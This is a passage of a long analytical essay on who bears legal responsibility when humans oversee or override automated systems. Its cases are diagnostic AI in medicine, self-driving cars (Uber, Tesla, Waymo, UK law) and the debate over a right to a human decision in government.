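Requiring an explanation for each recommendation is harder to defend. Doctors prescribe drugs because trials show that they work, and often can't explain why one patient responds and another doesn't. Berz replies that regulators test AI less rigorously than drugs, but this seems to be an argument for better trials. Explanations can also mislead. In the CORA experiment, the citations made dermatologists worse at rejecting wrong answers.

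Endorsement is a more convincing condition, and one of Froomkin and colleagues' own examples supports it. Defibrillators became the standard when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them. But *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* show that American courts can require a precaution that no professional body has endorsed. Endorsement also gives the professional body some practical control over diagnoses, because only doctors who depart from its advice have to explain themselves.

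### What a disagreement tells the doctor

Suppose a machine gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 95% of patients and a doctor for 88%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the patients the machine gets wrong are no harder for the doctor than any others. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 836 | 44 |
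| **Doctor wrong** | 114 | 6 |

The doctor and the machine disagree about 158 patients, and the machine is right about 114 of them. The doctor will make 120 wrong diagnoses if she overrides the machine whenever they disagree, and 50 if she always follows it. A lawyer for an injured patient could therefore argue that when she overrode the machine, she should have expected to be wrong 72% of the time.

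In practice, the doctor's and the machine's errors are rarely independent, because a blurred scan, for example, is hard for both to read. If both were wrong on 30 patients instead of six, they would disagree on 110, and the machine would be right in 90 of those cases, or 82%.

The doctor can do better if she has information the machine lacks. A patient might mention an old injury that explains a shadow on his scan. Suppose she learns a fact like this in half of the 44 disagreements in which she is right, and in a tenth of the 114 in which she is wrong. If she overrides the machine only in those cases, she will do so about 33 times and be right in 22. The number of wrong diagnoses falls to about 39, from 50 when the machine decides alone.

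An override is more likely right than wrong only if such a fact is at least 2.6 times as common when she is right as when the machine is. Feeling sure does not necessarily meet that threshold. Most of the bail judges described earlier presumably had reasons for overriding the algorithm, but their overrides were no better than random.

The 72% is also an average of two very different kinds of disagreement. Suppose the doctor screens 100,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease, and each accuracy rate is the same for sick and healthy people.

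| | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy | Machine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine finds disease, doctor doesn't** | 114 | 4,356 | 2.6% |
| **Doctor finds disease, machine doesn't** | 44 | 11,286 | 99.6% |

A doctor who rejects the machine's alarm is correct about 97% of the time, even though the machine is more accurate overall. Most people are healthy, so most of the alarms she rejects are false.

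A doctor may still have a duty to investigate a machine's diagnosis. If a missed case costs the patient the equivalent of $1 million, a 2.6% chance of disease carries an expected loss of about $26,000, so a $500 scan that would settle the question is clearly worth having. A court could reasonably require that scan without requiring her to accept the diagnosis.

### How mock jurors judge an override

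A jury sees the case after the harm has happened, which was a problem for radiologists even before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out on the image. An AI system may have flagged the abnormality when the specialist read the image, and according to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images.

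A 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI* suggests that this record could matter in court. It involved more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) gives results for two hypothetical cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 72.9% when the radiologist missed a brain bleed and 78.7% when the radiologist missed a lung cancer. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

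Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, which is sensible. In the screening example, the doctor rejects 4,470 alarms, 114 of them wrongly, and only those 114 can lead to a lawsuit over a missed disease. Jurors who hear about one of them may think that ignoring the machine is reckless unless they also learn that the doctor was right to reject the other 4,356.

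Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran an earlier experiment on treatment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They asked US adults about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient came to harm. The 1,356 participants in the analysis rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

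Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings. Higher numbers mean participants judged the decision more reasonable.

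| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

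In 2020, the AI's agreement with the doctor raised the rating by 1.22 points, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. In the 2023 US sample, these effects were 0.42 and 0.29. They may be smaller because people had become less impressed by AI, or because the two studies recruited participants through different companies.

A doctor who wants to avoid liability is safer accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care, because all four groups thought accepting it was more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting its advice fairly similarly. The pressure to follow the AI is therefore strongest when its advice matches professional custom, and a doctor who provides standard care against unorthodox advice faces much less risk of liability than Froomkin and colleagues suggest. That could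 change if following the AI became customary.

These were individual judgements of short written cases. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the evidence, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. A rating of 4.74 also does not amount to a verdict of negligence.

How a doctor works with the AI may also matter. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes another experiment in which 282 participants judged a hypothetical claim against a radiologist. Bettelheim reports the finding that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk of liability, and asks whether doctors have time to do it.

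### If doctors withdraw

Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to have doctors review the machine's diagnoses at first. But the machine saves money only if it replaces some of the doctors' work, so each remaining doctor will get more cases, until she can do little more than catch absurd results. Her legal responsibility will probably stay the same. Students will then choose other specialties, and hospitals will have fewer experts to hire.

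Froomkin and colleagues give mixed evidence for this. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of replacement by AI discouraged many students from choosing radiology. In the United States, however, the share of applicants to diagnostic radiology programmes in 2017–18 was the highest since 2010. They also accept that cost alone could push hospitals to replace doctors, so changing malpractice law might only slow the process.

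Their concern about data is that if few radiologists remain, nobody may be available to label scans properly. Many diagnostic machines train on scans that experts have labelled, and a sharper scanner may require a new set of labels. An old machine can sometimes label images for its successor, but only if patients have both kinds of scan, which for CT means extra radiation.

The problem becomes more serious if machines also choose treatments. A machine that always prescribes a drug for a certain cancer produces no new evidence about whether radiotherapy would work better. If radiotherapy is better, the machine could keep prescribing the drug for years, and no one could detect the mistake from its records.

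This is the most speculative part of the argument, as Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge. Biopsies and patients' later health can supply labels without a radiologist's opinion, though slow-growing tumours may take years to show up. Researchers can also run trials. Cancer trials regularly compare two active treatments, although Froomkin and colleagues say that ethics rules out control groups for deadly diseases. Somebody still has to suspect a problem and design the trial, which would be difficult if doctors had lost the relevant skill. The colonoscopy study described earlier suggests that doctors could lose it, but doesn't prove that they would.

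Froomkin and colleagues propose to set the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor. A patient could not win merely by showing that the doctor had departed from the machine's diagnosis, but the doctor would still have to show that the decision was appropriate. They prefer this to excusing every override that isn't grossly negligent, which they think would encourage too many overrides. Their concern is reasonable, because in the example of 1,000 patients, a doctor who overrode the machine whenever they disagreed would add 70 wrong diagnoses.

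The proposal would be expensive because hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor. It might also produce little of the data it is meant to protect. The most useful cases for correcting the machine are those in which the doctor is right and the machine is wrong. The example has 44 of these, but if the machine's accuracy rose to 99%, there would be only about nine, among 128 disagreements. Froomkin and colleagues admit they can't be sure this would be enough.

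The proposal would leave courts to decide what counts as meaningful review. A hospital could employ a doctor to satisfy the rule and give her no more time to review each case than Cigna's medical directors reportedly had. The rule would then protect her job but not the skill or independent judgement that justified keeping her.

### Where the law stands

Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, and that relying on AI is far from being the professional custom in most areas of medicine. Experts told Bettelheim that the United States has few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. More precedents may come soon. Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, show that the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, while the first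 over MRI came after only four years.

For now, legal responsibility stays mainly with the clinician. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes this as the traditional position, which becomes harder to apply when a person and an algorithm both contribute to a decision. According to Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, insurers also hold doctors responsible for wrong results they sign off on, and do not accept that following the AI automatically meets the standard of care. This is the insurers' reading of the law, but it may influence what doctors do. A doctor could therefore face a claim for overriding a correct recommendation or for following a wrong one.

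Contracts can reinforce this position. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, so their formal authority protected the company however much practical control the software had over their decisions.

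In a European Society of Radiology survey of radiologists, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the October framework from the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. In November the association called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants a hospital or insurer that requires a particular product to be held responsible for that product's harmful errors.

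Such a law would help a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation, particularly if she had no way to check the data behind it. It would be less useful to a doctor who overrides a correct recommendation, since the product would not have caused the injury. If legislators protect only doctors who follow the machine, they will give doctors another reason to follow it.

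## Who answers for harm when a machine acts and a person supervises?

A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic machine can usually stop and think before she treats anyone. In a car or an aircraft, the machine acts first, and the person supervising it may have only seconds to notice and correct a mistake. If the supervisor fails and someone dies, a court has to decide how much of the blame belongs to the supervisor and how much to the company that built or ran the machine.

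### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering body, divides driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, the person does most of the driving. Levels 2 to 5 differ mainly in what the person in the driver's seat must do.

| Level | Who watches the road | What the person must do | Warning before she has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | Correct the car at any moment | None guaranteed |
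| 3 | The car, in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks | Usually some seconds |
| 4 | The car, in a set area or conditions | Nothing, because the car can stop safely by itself | None needed |
| 5 | The car, everywhere | Nothing | None needed |

A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which many countries apply, normally requires a Level 3 car to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. Wagner cites studies in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds and more than 800 in 30. A driver could therefore get the full legal warning and have her hands on the wheel in time, but still not understand the traffic around her.

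At Level 2 there is no handover, because the law treats the driver as if she had been driving all along.

### Too much blame or none

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for an accident often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the machine. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

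One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the aircraft gave the pilots control without its usual protections. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the most extreme angle the computer rejected its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. French investigators included the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

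Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves only the pilot to fault. US rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over it.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had given no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, especially if the operator had some sign that something was wrong. The Therac-25 technicians' only sign was patients' complaints of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries.

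Research on public opinion is mixed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study in which people held human drivers less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because they thought the drivers had less control. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found that blame can also move towards people. They gave 199 mock jurors written cases about harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again between the company, the user and the victim. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers measured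 it. These results may not apply to drivers, because using a chatbot is not much like supervising a car.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worries about accidents for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. So when an ordinary machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does, because she could predict it. When it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.

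Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that learn while in use. He imagines a Mars rover that records how each stretch of ground looks and how hard it was to cross, then uses these records to choose its route. If the rover drives into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no such command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on data it had gathered on Mars. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

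Matthias's argument is more convincing for a particular error than for the decision to use the machine. A programmer may not know which hole the rover will fall into, but does know that it will sometimes misjudge the ground, and can test the rover or limit its speed. Matthias accepts part of this when he says that the maker of a learning lift could be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

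### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
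|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approached at 45 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a crash was imminent, but did not brake hard | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer |

Uber designed its system not to use emergency braking when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the driver to act instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and removed the second employee who used to ride in its test cars. It recorded its drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

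Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* says that they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Because the software was unfinished, Vasquez had to watch the road all the time, as at Level 2. Whether lawyers classify the car as Level 3 or Level 4 hardly affects that duty.

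Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a real chance to prevent the death. The car travelled more than 110 metres after it detected Herzberg, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Phone records showed that Vasquez was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on one phone while she looked at a work messaging program on another.

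But the NTSB also described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to prevent. Uber's decisions made it more likely that a driver would stop watching and more dangerous if she did. Vasquez deserved some blame, but she was the only one convicted, so Elish's idea explains the uneven punishment better than it explains the blame.

There was no real responsibility gap. Uber knew that software under development would make mistakes, and people there chose which safeguards to remove, even if probably nobody at the company could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a cyclist. It may have been easier to prove one driver's inattention, which was on video, than a crime based on a series of management decisions.

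### A jury divides the fault

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. While he looked for it, his Model S ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (August 2025), a federal jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that Tesla owes more than $42 million in compensation for its share of the fault and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish misconduct. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

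The plaintiffs said the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were watching, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers. Tesla had itself described the driver's role in a way that fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla told viewers of a 2016 video, later shown to have been staged, that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

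McGee did not bear all the blame, but this may have depended on who was hurt. If he had been the victim, most states would have barred his claim because he was mostly (67%) to blame. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Injured passengers do not always win either. Fortune (2023) reports that a jury cleared Tesla after two passengers sued over a fatal crash. Tesla argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence Autopilot was on.

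In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups support Tesla's appeal. They say that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that carmakers will offer fewer safety features if offering one can make them liable for leaving out others.

If McGee was pressing the accelerator, he had much more control than someone only supervising, which supports the jury's decision to give him most of the fault. The point about other cars is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a car that limited its hands-free system to mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention, but it is less clear that these features would have saved Benavides Leon, because McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

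The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September the victims' side defended the verdict, arguing that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

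A Florida bill would have limited such liability and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, notes that the bill's sponsor can file it again.

### Deciding in advance who is responsible

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. If the car may signal for someone to take over, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, that person commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The company responsible for the authorised car answers to the regulator, which can fine the company, order changes or suspend the car's authorisation.

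The user-in-charge must still insure the car, stay fit to drive and take over when the car signals her to. If she has not taken over by the end of the warning period, she loses her immunity for what happens next. The length of that period will therefore determine how much her immunity protects her.

Injured people have a separate route to compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When a self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to prove a defect or find a careless person, so they can still be compensated even if there is a responsibility gap.

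The 2024 Act's immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. Both had a duty to monitor the road, so neither would have been a user-in-charge. The Act protects people who no longer have to supervise, but drivers who supervise Level 2 systems remain fully legally responsible. The Act also restricts marketing that is likely to make drivers think such a system can safely drive unmonitored.

Most of these rules are not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

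### How good does the machine have to be?

The 2024 Act requires ministers to set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average human driver's, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

Suppose human drivers as a whole have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, and careful and competent drivers would have 40. A self-driving system with 60 would prevent 40% of the crashes if it replaced every driver, but it would fail the British test of being at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. A careful driver who switched to it would also be in more danger than before.

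A system with 20 crashes is safer than both kinds of human driver but has twice as many crashes as the best system. Requiring every maker to match the best system would encourage improvement, but it would also make nearly all of them liable for cars that are much safer than human drivers. A car could also fall below the standard as soon as a competitor released better software.

Courts face a similar choice when they judge a particular crash. In a product liability case, the jury considers whether the product was defective. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Florida juries can judge this by asking whether a car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

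In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott proposes that courts judge a machine's conduct by the rules of negligence if its maker can show that it is safer than a reasonable person at the task. If a child ran in front of a self-driving car too late for any careful driver to stop, the maker would owe nothing, even if a better sensor were possible. Abbott wants to encourage automation where it saves lives, since a maker may otherwise face stricter liability than the more dangerous human driver its machine replaces.

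The disadvantage is that the child's family would get no compensation from the maker, and the maker would have less reason to install the better sensor. Under Abbott's proposal, a jury would also still have to divide the fault in cases like *Benavides*, in which the driver and the car both contributed.

Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would also judge people by what a machine would have done. A driver could then be negligent for failing to avoid a crash that no human could have avoided, so driving at all would become a legal risk.

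Hand's formula for negligence gives a rough idea of when it might be reasonable to call a person negligent for driving herself instead of taking a robotaxi. Suppose she has one injury crash per million miles, each crash costs $500,000, and a robotaxi would prevent 82% of them. On a 10-mile journey, the robotaxi prevents an expected loss of $4.10. If it costs $10 more than driving, it is hard to call her negligent. If it costs only $2 more, the charge is harder to dismiss, although a careful driver would gain less from switching than an average one.

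### Safe on average, careless in a particular case

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. The company says its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

That month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

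Injury statistics do not capture behaviour like this unless somebody gets hurt. A careful driver would not try to pass a police car blocking the road, and a good safety record doesn't excuse doing so. A human taxi driver with 20 years of safe driving is still negligent if she runs a red light and hits someone.

An average over all roads may also be a poor guide to freeways if most of the miles were on city streets. Cars with the same software may all keep misreading a road closure until the company fixes the fault, whereas one person's mistake doesn't automatically spread to other drivers. By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

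But banning the cars everywhere would probably have led to more injuries, since many passengers would have gone back to human drivers. California's narrower response left Waymo's cars on city streets. A regulator can use a system's average safety record to decide whether it should operate at all, and particular failures to decide where it should stop operating.

### When the pilot may not land by hand

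Aviation rules already forbid ordinary manual landings in some conditions. In very thick fog, classed as Category III, airliners generally have to land automatically, though some aircraft have an approved alternative, a transparent display that guides the pilot through a manual landing. In the most extreme approved conditions, the pilot may see only about 75 metres along the runway. An airliner landing at a typical speed of 140 knots covers that distance in about one second, so nobody could judge the landing by eye.

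This is a limited precedent for banning human drivers. It covers one manoeuvre, performed on specially equipped runways by trained crews whose airlines have approval for it. A pilot who cannot meet the conditions can also wait or land elsewhere.

The pilot remains the final authority and can abandon the landing and climb away. But for landings in the lowest visibility, regulators require equipment that can complete the landing after a single fault, rather than relying on the pilot to take over from a failing system just above the runway. Uber, by contrast, left emergency braking in its test car to a driver who had 1.2 seconds to react.

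## Why keep the decision with a person if the machine is more accurate?

In very thick fog, regulators generally require airliners to land automatically because a pilot could not land as safely by eye. The same reasoning could justify letting software decide on bail, benefits or housing wherever it made fewer mistakes than officials. Many governments nonetheless support some form of right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them.

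*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines the main arguments for such a right and rejects it, though it accepts that many government systems are badly flawed. Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, so that governments respond to a bad system by improving it. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) points out that he is not calling for machines to replace people immediately or everywhere.

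### Attention to the particular case

A person can notice a fact that nobody thought to build into the software. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was found only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

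Huq replies that a right to human review would also help people whom the software had correctly refused. They can appeal too, and the reviewer will believe some of their false stories. Suppose software refuses 1,000 housing applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Twenty of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and so do 100 of the correctly refused. If the reviewer corrects 16 of the 20 errors but also reverses 20 correct refusals, the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 104.

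Whether that is a worse result depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which a count of errors doesn't measure. If refusing an eligible family is twice as bad as housing an ineligible one, the reviewer has done more good than harm. Huq rightly says that housing an ineligible family has victims too, because an eligible family may lose the home.

Huq's evidence that human review adds errors comes mostly from officials who overrode predictions, such as probation officers judging who would reoffend. Checking a background report is different because an official can telephone a court or compare dates of birth without predicting anything. Huq would rather correct the data for everyone, which is the better remedy for a recurring fault but may come too late for someone who needs a home now.

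Better data also can't settle a case if the law leaves the answer open. Koulu (2020) argues in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that officials' discretion brings common sense and proportion to rigid rules. Huq thinks a reviewer can add little when the law specifies in advance which facts matter, as a speed limit does. But he considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, which is a large exception. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, for example, is partly a moral judgement, and there may be no agreed answer to measure a machine's accuracy against.

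### Mistakes that a system repeats

If one official wrongly refuses an applicant, another may approve her, but software with the same fault will keep refusing her and everyone like her until somebody corrects it. Human reviewers might notice the pattern.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap. The reviewers were also a poor safeguard if nearly half of the accusations they let through were false.

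Huq objects that a uniform system is easier to repair. An engineer can correct a fault in all future cases at once, but nobody can do that with the habits of a thousand officials. People are also inconsistent. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges increased sharply, and in some places almost doubled, according to studies that Huq cites.

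Auditors could therefore catch repeated errors better than reviewers who see one case at a time. But they need something to compare the system's decisions with, so officials could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output. Nobody would have to approve the rest.

### Being judged by someone who can understand

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two forms of the argument from dignity. In the strong form, letting software make an important decision about a person treats that person as an object, however good the decision is. In the weaker form, a human decision-maker matters for what she can do, such as consider the person's circumstances and let him contest others' assumptions about him.

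Huq doubts that officials treat people so well. A claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who decides in minutes and may dislike her. He suggests that an impersonal system could be less humiliating, and mentions a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

Human decisions can treat people as objects too. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed a government minister to order the military to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the law treated the passengers as objects.

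A defender of the human decision can reply that comfort is different from respect. A machine may be easier to face because it can't think badly of a claimant, but it also can't understand what losing her home would mean to her. Similarly, Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the case for replacing flawed human judgement tends to leave out. This reply is convincing only if the official listens. It also supports giving people a choice, since some would prefer the machine.

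### Decisions that citizens can follow

In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) makes an argument that could hold even if machines decided better. The philosopher David Estlund, discussing epistocracy (rule by those who know most), argues that expertise does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Danaher applies this to "algocracy", or government by algorithm. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow for "human participation in and comprehension of" them (quoted in Koulu, 2020, *Human Control over Automation*). A system could make excellent decisions and still fail this test if nobody could follow or influence them.

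Huq responds to such arguments that states already do many things without involving individuals or giving them reasons. Legislatures pass laws without hearing everyone affected, the US Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation, and a criminal trial may baffle the defendant. A legislature could also debate the rules that a system applies. This works for an income limit but much less well for a model whose criteria the legislators couldn't state, because they would be approving criteria they had never discussed.

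Having an official approve each output doesn't solve this problem if she can't explain the output either. Danaher considers resisting such systems and accommodating them, but he doubts that either would work, at least without risking other things people value in public decision-making.

### The case for removing the person

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further than Huq and argues for a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, where it outperforms people. She would prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. She thinks high stakes are a reason to use whatever makes the fewest mistakes, whereas legislators tend to insist on a person in such cases.

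She wants lawmakers to compare machines with the people they would replace, rather than with perfection. The comparison would cover performance, access, how well each can explain its decisions, how easily others can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. One of her examples is a rule that lets aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot and have accurate enough instruments. She also cites Colleen Chien's proposal that states use automation to clear the criminal records of people who qualify, without requiring them to apply.

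Record clearing is a persuasive example because the law already defines who qualifies, and a slow manual process denies people something they are owed. Lobel's argument is weaker where people disagree about the goal, because they must agree on what counts as a good result before they can judge which decision-maker performs better.

Some of her evidence is also weaker than it looks. She cites a US road safety agency's figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. According to the agency's report, the driver's error is often only the last failure in a chain, and the figure doesn't assign the cause of the crash. Automated cars also make errors.

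Lobel opposes a general right to know that a machine made a decision, because she thinks disclosure can increase irrational distrust. This is hard to reconcile with Danaher's requirement, because someone who doesn't know that software refused her application can't ask whether the software was any good.

### Nine reasons to involve a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person may play in an automated decision, and only some of them concern accuracy. The last column of the table applies their list to an official who approves every output without reading it.

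| Role | Purpose | Could she still play it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt results to circumstances | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Only if she notices the failure |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Only by inventing them afterwards |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected | No |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | She can take the blame, but often unfairly |
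| Stand-in | Show that someone has responded to worries about automation | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes, a little |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Yes |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Yes |

These roles can conflict. A judge who hears a defendant in person may treat him with more respect than software could, but predict his behaviour less well. In 2023 a California bill would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Its supporters said it would protect both road safety and the jobs of the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and vetoed a nearly identical one in 2024. Lobel agrees with him that a human override could make the trucks less safe. If that is right, the law would have saved jobs but caused more crashes.

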